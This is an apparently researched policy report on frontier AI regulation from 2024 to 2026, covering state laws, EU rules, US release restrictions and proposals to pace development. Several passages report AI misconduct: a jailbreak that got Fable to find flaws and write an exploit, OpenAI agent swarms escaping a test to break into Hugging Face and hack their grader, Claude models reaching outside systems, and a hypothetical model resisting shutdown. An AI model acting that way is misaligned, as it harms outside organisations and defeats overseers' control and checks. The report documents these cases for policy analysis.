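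Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, saying it could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). That would be a good objection to a law about biased hiring software, where the danger depends on the use. It is less convincing for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because such a model is dangerous even in an ordinary chat window. The bill's use of training cost as a sign of danger was a real weakness, since it would have missed a cheap model that specialised in biology.

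### SB 53: publish a plan and follow it

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to help California design better rules. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. Their group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025), recommended more disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Its contributors included Percy Liang and Rishi Bommasani, who in 2022 had proposed an independent review board for AI models.

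Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on the report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the nearly final text, describes the bill as "very light-touch". Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must explain in their safety frameworks how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but they don't have to meet any particular standard of safety. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

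A developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release. This rules out late safety reports like those of 2025, but a report published on release day still gives nobody time to object beforehand. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models.

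To reduce opposition, lawmakers removed or weakened several parts of the bill:

| Earlier version of SB 53 | Version of September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Independent audits from 2030 | No required audits |
| Maximum fine of $10 million | Maximum fine of $1 million |
| Strictest duties start at $100 million in annual revenue | Strictest duties start at $500 million |
| Risk assessments of internal use are public | The state receives summaries in confidence |
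| Whistleblower protection includes contractors | Employees only |

A fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company in the top group. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, and up to 30% for later ones. For a typical covered model, the 10% maximum would have been at least $10 million.

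Defining the top group by revenue partly follows Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), who argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws should regulate large developers rather than particular models or uses. SB 53 combines the developer-based and model-based approaches, since a company must also have trained, or begun training, a model above the computing threshold.

Anthropic supported SB 53, along with unions and AI safety groups. Its proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, had called disclosure a practical first step that could help lawmakers decide whether to regulate further. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business associations opposed it unless lawmakers changed it. An early version passed the state senate 37 to 0. The California Governor's Office (2025) announced on 29 September, exactly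 a year after the veto of SB 1047, that Newsom had signed SB 53.

SB 53 doesn't let anyone stop a release merely because a model is too dangerous. A company that had promised to withhold such a model could rewrite its framework, but would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### New York, Illinois and the political committees

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way after the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version prohibited releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53 by removing the limit on releases and reducing the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. New York kept one stricter rule, which gives large developers 72 hours to report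 a serious safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The law takes effect in January 2027.

By then AI companies and investors were also spending heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Meta set up a separate committee for state politics in California. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The RAISE Act was mostly a disclosure law by the time Hochul signed it, so companies that support disclosure in general may not all accept a particular disclosure law.

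Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, two years before the ones California dropped would have begun. They should make it harder for a company to publish a good framework and then ignore it. But a developer may release several models between audits, so an auditor could easily find a problem only after the model is public.

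### The European Union's code and its powers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, left much of the detail for frontier models to a Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, including Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter. Nearly a thousand people from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments commented on drafts and attended meetings. AI developers also had their own workshops with the drafters, and some campaign groups complained that these gave developers too much influence.

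Developers who sign the safety chapter of the code, published in July 2025, promise to release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They set their own criteria and normally report to the Commission's AI Office before release. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless they can't find anyone qualified or can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed. Drafters moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory must assess to a list of risks to consider. This disappointed civil rights groups more than people worried about catastrophes, whose main concerns stayed on the mandatory list.

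OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act still applies to Meta.

The Act contains much stronger powers than the code. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall one from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

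This power over releases is real but limited. A company doesn't need the Commission's permission to launch a model, so the Commission would probably act after people had started using it. Europe also can't stop a release in the United States or recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

### Disclosure, audits and vetoes

The camps may be able to agree on disclosure but not on vetoes. The table compares the laws on the points most relevant to this conclusion.

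| Law | Required outside checks | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Annual audits from 2026 | A court, if the attorney general asked |
| California SB 53 (2025) | None | None |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | None | None |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Annual audits from 2028 | None |
| EU AI Act and code | Independent evaluators, with exceptions, for companies that sign the code | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |

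The American laws mostly fit this conclusion. The California and New York legislatures each passed a bill that limited releases, but each state's governor signed only a version without that limit. However, Newsom's stated objections to California's SB 1047 were about which systems it covered, so the limit may not have been why he vetoed it. Anthropic was also willing to support SB 1047 while it still included the limit.

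Europe is a clearer exception, since its legislators gave the Commission a power that American companies would probably not have accepted voluntarily. The EU could insist on this power because it controls access to a large market, where most of the leading developers still sell their models. California's attorney general had similar leverage over OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, and used it to secure a veto for the nonprofit's safety committee.

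Disclosure rules also met opposition. Business groups fought SB 53 even after lawmakers had weakened it, and a requirement for independent audits failed in California before one passed in Illinois. Companies seem most opposed to rules that would let an outsider judge a model too dangerous and act before anyone is hurt. Audits are a step towards that, which may be why they have been harder to require than published reports. Discussion has helped people agree on disclosure rules, but so far vetoes over releases have come from governments with leverage.

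Even the sponsors of the state laws doubt that the laws are enough. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on the laboratories to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify. They made the call in September, weeks after more than 1,100 AI company employees had signed a letter about pacing. The five legislators, from New York, Illinois and California, expected AI to advance faster than governments could act and thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

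## The US government restricts releases, April to December 2026

By the end of 2025, California and New York had settled for AI laws that put no limit on releases. In 2026 the Trump administration began restricting frontier models without any new law. In June it barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, which led the company to take both offline for everyone. It also persuaded OpenAI to limit another model to about 20 customers. Most of these restrictions ended within three weeks. In August officials finished a framework for reviewing later models but refused to publish it.

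### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic imposed the first restriction itself. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and warned that the model was too good at finding software flaws to distribute widely. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations so they could repair their own systems first.

The White House opposed Anthropic's next plan, which was to add about 70 more organisations. Each new member could fix more software but was also one more place from which the model might leak, so reasonable people could disagree about the number. No law or agreement established who should decide. The programme still grew, and by early June about 200 firms had access, including Apple, Cisco and Nvidia, as Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

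Anthropic's warning also changed the mood in Washington. David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained that Amodei had "spiked the cortisol level" there by describing Mythos as, in effect, a cyber weapon. But Sacks conceded there was "some truth to it", O'Brien reported.

### The executive order of 2 June

An early draft of Trump's executive order asked developers to give the government new models 90 days before release. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted about 14 days, according to PixelMind AI's summary of an Axios report. The White House withdrew the draft over concerns about competition with China, according to Your AI Reference (2026), which cited the Council on Foreign Relations. The version Trump signed on 2 June set a maximum of 30 days.

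Under the final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of a model's hacking abilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". Officials and the developer choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can improve their defences.

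Developers take part voluntarily. The order says it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a legal website, argued that Trump couldn't lawfully have created one by executive order without either an existing law, which the order didn't invoke, or a new one from Congress.

The 30 days end when the model goes to trusted partners, and the order doesn't limit how long those partners may have it before the public does. The classified test covers only hacking, so the scheme would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a dangerous biological virus.

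*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, notes other possible gaps. A major developer might decline to take part, or 30 days might be too short to find a danger. Attackers might also target government systems that hold details of frontier models.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. The public got Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, while only Glasswing members got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on cybersecurity safeguards. The US government, UK AISI, private groups and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

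At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required a government licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Quartz (2026) reported that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

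The letter gave no specific reason, but officials had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix any flaws, and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a problem.

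The dispute is partly about how Fable's safeguards work. Its classifiers block clearly dangerous requests, such as one for a complete attack on a company's network. To leave a margin for error, they also block ambiguous requests and many that are probably harmless, so a user who gets past them may obtain only harmless help. Anthropic considered Amazon's jailbreak a minor one of this kind. A "universal" jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, would be much worse, and Anthropic said nobody had found one for Fable.

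Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models. Anthropic stood to benefit from these results, but Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, also found no risks beyond those of other public models, O'Brien reported.

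If that is right, the shutdown deprived defenders of a useful tool while barely hindering attackers, who could have used another model. The government's best argument rests on what people knew on 12 June. A technique that had produced one small exploit might have produced a more serious one, and Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak. That could justify a short pause for testing, but it is harder to justify 90 minutes' notice and a shutdown of nearly three weeks.

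### Is using a chatbot an export?

Lutnick's letter relied on export control law, which normally governs goods and technology going abroad. HEAL Security reported that the letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging and foundational technologies. Under a related rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country.

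The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which can impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public comment. The department had previously sent such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

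Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was plausible but depended on what Anthropic was exporting. A model's weights are clearly technology, but they stay on the company's servers, so controlling them would affect foreign employees rather than ordinary users. Some of those employees might be needed to fix the flaw. Instructions for a cyberattack might also count as controlled technology. That could justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters were inadequate.

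Using a model is less clearly an export. American export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners who use software on American servers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't fully cover it.

The letter's text became public within days and made the government's position look weaker. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the letter covered the two models themselves and didn't mention individual answers. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, called the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", Gizmodo reported.

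Anthropic complied and negotiated. It had little reason to sue if talks could bring its models back within weeks, because a court case could easily take longer. A short restriction may therefore work almost as well when the government's legal authority is doubtful as when it is sound.

### How the two models returned

Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other officials to negotiate. Amodei, who had a worse relationship with the administration, took a hands-off role to reduce friction, according to Wingrove and Metz.

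On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the work had "yielded significant progress" and let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations. Fable stayed offline. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable but returned first. Its users were a small group of vetted defenders, who are much easier to supervise than the public.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the main fix, a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its other American and foreign partners.

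CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested the safeguards from before and after the repair. Anthropic says CAISI agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is awkward for the department, which had blocked Fable with the older safeguards.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important models, help from its engineers and computing power for tests. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began writing a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scale has four criteria:

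- How much does the jailbreak add to what existing tools can do?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can other people find it?

Anthropic's tests suggest that Amazon's jailbreak would have scored low on the first criterion. A common scale might have made the June argument more useful, since officials and the company would at least have been disagreeing about the same questions. But somebody still has to assign the scores and decide which score justifies a recall.

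### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 Sol openly in late June. After it showed the government its plans, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked it to start with a small group of approved partners. In *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

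OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened Sol to the roughly 20 customers. "Bad news," Altman wrote on social media, explaining that the government had asked for a limited preview. OpenAI argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become permanent, because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, foreign partners and people who defend computer systems. The company accepted the process this once as the "strongest path" to a wider release within weeks.

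There were reasons to be cautious about Sol. OpenAI and the administration considered it about as capable as Mythos 5, according to Quartz. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some components of an attack but didn't build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol had not reached the company's Critical threshold, but acknowledged that tests can't cover every way of combining a model with other tools.

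CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and the Commerce Department then approved the public launch, according to The Decoder. General release began on 9 July.

A White House official rejected the word "approval", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, and decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". This may be legally correct, since OpenAI had received a request rather than a licence requirement. But OpenAI had also just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market, and Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World.

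| Model | Restriction | Length | Known testing or repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Offline for everyone from 12 June to 1 July | 19 days | New classifier, CAISI tests |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Offline from 12 June; some US organisations cleared on 26 June | 14 days until the first clearance, longer for other partners | Talks and safety work with the government |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 customers from 26 June to 9 July | 13 days | CAISI tests, further testing by OpenAI and its partners |

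The clearest safety improvement was Fable's new classifier, which closed a gap that Anthropic considered minor. OpenAI used Sol's preview partly to check whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work. Nobody has publicly identified a dangerous flaw that CAISI found or OpenAI repaired in those 13 days. The tests may still have been worthwhile, because officials can't know that a model is safe enough until someone has tested it. But there is no good public evidence that the delay prevented an attack.

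The review also could not prevent harm during a developer's internal tests, because it governed which customers could use a model. In July, Sol was one of two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems during such a test.

### The unpublished framework

The executive order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary review. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and officials met the deadline but would not say what was in the final version. The test and the threshold for covered models were classified, but the framework as a whole was not. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," an official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

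On 4 August the White House presented the framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Nvidia staff also took part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Officials didn't let attendees scan or photograph the document, so companies had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026).

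People at the briefings told reporters some of the framework's contents. It covers closed models that are "state of the art" and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. One source summarised the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that models under review must stay in highly secure environments, with detailed logs of who uses them and limits on employees' access. It is unclear whether those limits apply to the developer's employees, the government's or both. If they apply to the developer's, a review could slow the company's internal use of a model as well as its release.

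Officials from several agencies would carry out the reviews, with no single office in charge. Fortune (2026) reported that they asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. Testing a nearly finished model shows officials what customers will get. But they may first see the model after the developer has used it internally for months, when changing it or its launch date is most expensive.

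The framework excludes open models, even though nobody can take back weights once they are published. Some of the best open models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen, are Chinese, and their developers would have little reason to join a voluntary American scheme. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen." Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the exemption could help Chinese companies.

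Fortune reported that some smaller and open-source developers feared the opposite effect, that customers would come to prefer closed models because the government appeared to have approved them. Both effects are possible, because open models would avoid the delay but lack the apparent endorsement.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first major model known to have gone through a review after August. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that on 2 September Altman told Lutnick in a public interview that the review had been a "productive process". OpenAI released Astra the next day, at first to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and within days to paying customers. OpenAI had already chosen to slow the release to add safety testing. There is no public sign that the government asked for a further delay or for changes to the model.

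Even less is known about Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. The length and result of any government review are not public. These later releases may have gone more smoothly because the process had improved or because developers had learned what officials wanted before submitting a model, but outsiders can't tell which.

Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October, two weeks after the White House announced a separate voluntary accord with AI companies.

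### Licensing without a licence

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, considers the arrangement a licensing system in practice. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argued that the administration was deciding what standards models must meet, who got early access and when the public could use them. He also argued that the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. He gave the example of a government that secretly names one party's national committee as a "trusted partner" before an election and leaves out the other party's.

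The libertarian Cato Institute reached a similar conclusion. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), Londoño called the process "a licensing system in disguise". He opposed a formal licensing agency for AI but thought this process was worse, because an agency would at least have to give reasons and allow appeals.

An official's testimony supports part of their argument. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the executive order. Companies that refuse a review may therefore face an export ban, so the review is not very voluntary.

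But Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards before the launch and still lost the model within four days of it, so it is not a simple example of a company punished for refusing tests. If Sacks is right, its offence was refusing to fix or withdraw Fable after the launch. Developers may find that more worrying than a licence, because a company with a licence normally knows that it may sell its product, and Anthropic's cooperation gave it no such assurance.

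The administration argues that it had to act on a real danger with the powers it had. Kessler said the letter to Anthropic "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. Congress had passed no law for such cases, and the restrictions were brief. Anthropic had said two months earlier that a model of this class was too dangerous to release widely, so officials could reasonably want to know whether the filters on the public version worked.

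Some critics of the directive think the government should have the power to restrict models. Days before the shutdown, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, provided there were protections against favouritism. Anthropic repeated this on 12 June and said the directive didn't meet that standard. Conner thought another administration might have taken the same action against Mythos. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review.

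Anthropic, Conner and Londoño all want Congress to write clear rules, although Londoño would limit them to significant risks. The camps agree more on this than they did over California's SB 1047. That bill would have required the attorney general to persuade a judge before stopping a model, whereas in June 2026 the US government needed only a letter.

### Voice, reasons and equal treatment

Safety researchers had some influence, mostly as testers. CAISI and UK AISI examined Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's researchers supplied the finding that led to the shutdown. But independent safety advocates had no formal part in the decisions. The three leading developers commented on the draft framework while advocates were still waiting to learn what it said. Foreign customers, the target of the June directive, had no representative either.

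The government had good access to the models but explained little. Keeping the classified test secret is sensible, since publishing it could help a developer train a model to pass it. That doesn't justify hiding which office makes the decision, how long a review can last or how a company can appeal. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who has co-written an AI bill, objected that appointees were deciding "company by company" who could use the newest models, O'Brien reported.

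Officials had the power to stop a release, which the testing institutes lacked, and they also applied it to products that customers were already using. This power depended on the company controlling access to the model. A company can withdraw a hosted model in an evening, but an export letter to Anthropic couldn't affect copies of Kimi K2.7 that people had already downloaded.

The government treated the two rivals differently. It made a request of OpenAI, which kept about 20 customers, but gave Anthropic an order that took both of its models offline. One possible reason is that Anthropic's Fable was already public and OpenAI's Sol was not. Another is politics. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over military uses of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export controls. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for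 similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. None of this proves that officials acted out of spite, but the lack of published standards makes it hard for them to show otherwise.

The process was fairly quick: each model began returning within the 30 days that the executive order allows for a review. But the export controls had no time limit, and a developer could hardly have predicted them. Kessler said the letter to Anthropic did not need the review by other departments that export licences normally get. He expected the government to write more rules for frontier releases, but told the same hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

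## Agreements to slow development, July to December 2026

When the US government restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June 2026, the dispute was about who could use finished models. By September, the heads of several leading developers were discussing how fast to train new models and what a company may do with a model before outsiders see it. OpenAI models had attacked another company during an internal test, and AI was doing much more of the work of building its successors, neither of which release controls would have prevented.

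### The Hugging Face incident

In July two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei described the models as a swarm of agents working together. Unprompted, they attacked targets unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves to help the group, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader", the program that scored its work. AI models had cheated on tests before, but breaking into another company's computers was more alarming.

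Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei was more worried about a later swarm with the same disregard for instructions and greater abilities. He thought such a swarm might be able, in six to 12 months, to take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast assumes that the models' hacking ability keeps improving but their behaviour doesn't.

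Other companies have had this problem too. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed a testing incident, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the attack, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. OpenAI also faces a class-action lawsuit over the attack.

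Release controls don't address Amodei's other worry either, which is recursive self-improvement, where AI models help build better AI models. He wrote that this was the main reason AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. If a company's best model is already helping to build the next one, withholding it from customers does little to slow development.

### The employees' letter and the leaders' replies

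On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,300 people eventually signed, including people at every American frontier developer, according to Fist and Khan, policy researchers at the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

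The signatories wanted a way to slow AI development but didn't say when anyone should use it. That made the letter easier to sign than the 2023 pause letter, because an employee who thought the current speed was fine could still want a way to slow down later. OpenAI's and Anthropic's official accounts posted messages of support. The companies risked little by doing so, because nobody had asked either of them to slow down alone.

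Amodei went further in September and wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed his call.

Amodei had not supported slowing down in 2023 because he thought nobody knew what to do with the extra time. Models then could hardly act in the world or deceive anyone, so studying them to prevent those dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he thought that another year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reason to value time more now, but it understates what a pause in 2023 could have achieved, because governments also needed time to write laws and train evaluators.

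He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access close to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. It could not take the other two alone.

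### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes how competing developers could agree to slow down. It was written three years before the heads of four such developers called for a slowdown. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development, and the other developers are told and pause related work too. Everyone then studies the dangerous ability and adds precautions, and work resumes only when it meets agreed safety thresholds.

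Suppose a test shows that one company's model can copy itself to other computers and resist being shut down. Under the scheme, its rivals would also stop work on similar models, so the company that had found and reported the danger wouldn't fall behind. No agreement obliged anyone else to stop when OpenAI paused part of its training after the July attack.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme:

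- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under pressure from the public.
- Developers agree in advance to pause together.
- Developers hire the same auditor and all agree to pause if any of their models fails.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause.

They thought the idea was promising but saw antitrust law as a serious obstacle. American law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement not to build better products looks a lot like one. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the US Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding kept buildings safe, because engineers competing on price would cut corners. The court ruled that competitors cannot justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous.

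This makes the second and third versions legally risky. In the first, each company acts alone, which is legal but leaves a careful company exposed to competitors. The fourth avoids the legal risk because the companies are obeying a law and don't need to agree among themselves.

Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The Justice Department could promise not to prosecute, but that wouldn't stop private lawsuits like the one four consumers have already filed. Only Congress could give the companies reliable protection. Agreeing on how to test models is legally safer than agreeing on how fast to improve them.

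Companies would also have to trust each other. A developer can see when a rival releases a model, but not when the rival starts a training run or lets a new model write code for the next one. Amodei therefore called evaluators inside companies "the key step for *verifiability*" and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Evaluators should ideally confirm that a company is keeping its promise without revealing how good its newest model is, because companies may take more risks when they know how close their rivals are.

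China is the hardest part, because Chinese developers could overtake American companies that slowed down for longer than their lead. At hacking, that lead may be only a few months. Scientific American reported that Anthropic has floated a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development, loosely modelled on treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The company said that leading laboratories would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed. This would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which are large objects that inspectors can count, because a training run happens inside a data centre that may be doing ordinary work the next day.

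Amodei would also keep China behind by restricting its access to advanced chips. He argues that this gives American companies enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz agrees. The two policies conflict somewhat, since China has less reason to agree to a slowdown with a country that is trying to hold it back. It might still agree if it feared losing control of AI more than losing the race. The two governments have at least set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

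### Who could block a model

Amodei's proposals for legislation changed over six months. In June, he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 were no longer enough. He wanted the United States to regulate frontier models somewhat as it regulates aircraft, with mandatory tests and government power to block or reverse a release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three risks worse.

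In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered the leaked bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Six weeks later Amodei published a new outline that was stronger than the leaked bill and, in some ways, than his June proposal.

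| | June essay | Bill leaked in October | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | A government agency, or private organisations it authorises and inspects | Evaluators, who need no licence | Government agencies, organisations they license, or both |
| What the government can block | Release | A model | Release, training and internal use |
| What it must show | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas, in light of outside tests | An imminent catastrophic risk, to a court | Unacceptable risk to the public, through a defined administrative process |
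| State laws | Not part of the proposal for testing | Overrides some | States can go further in most areas |

The standard of proof matters most. A court hearing would protect a company from sudden orders like the one Anthropic received in June, but "imminent" is a strict requirement. If evaluators found that a model could probably help a novice make a dangerous virus, the government might struggle to show that anyone was about to use it for that. The November standard would let officials act on the model's ability alone.

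It would also give officials considerable discretion, and there is no agreed method for deciding when a risk is unacceptable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) accepted that contested judgments were probably unavoidable, but still preferred giving the government this power to trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, and was writing for the group.

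Anthropic said it would rewrite the leaked bill's wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". By November, Amodei wanted federal law to be mostly a minimum standard and opposed protecting companies from lawsuits merely because they had complied with it. Mowshowitz strongly agreed on both points. Still, a company's lobbying in Congress is usually better evidence of what it will accept than its chief executive's essays, so the revised bill will be worth comparing with the November outline.

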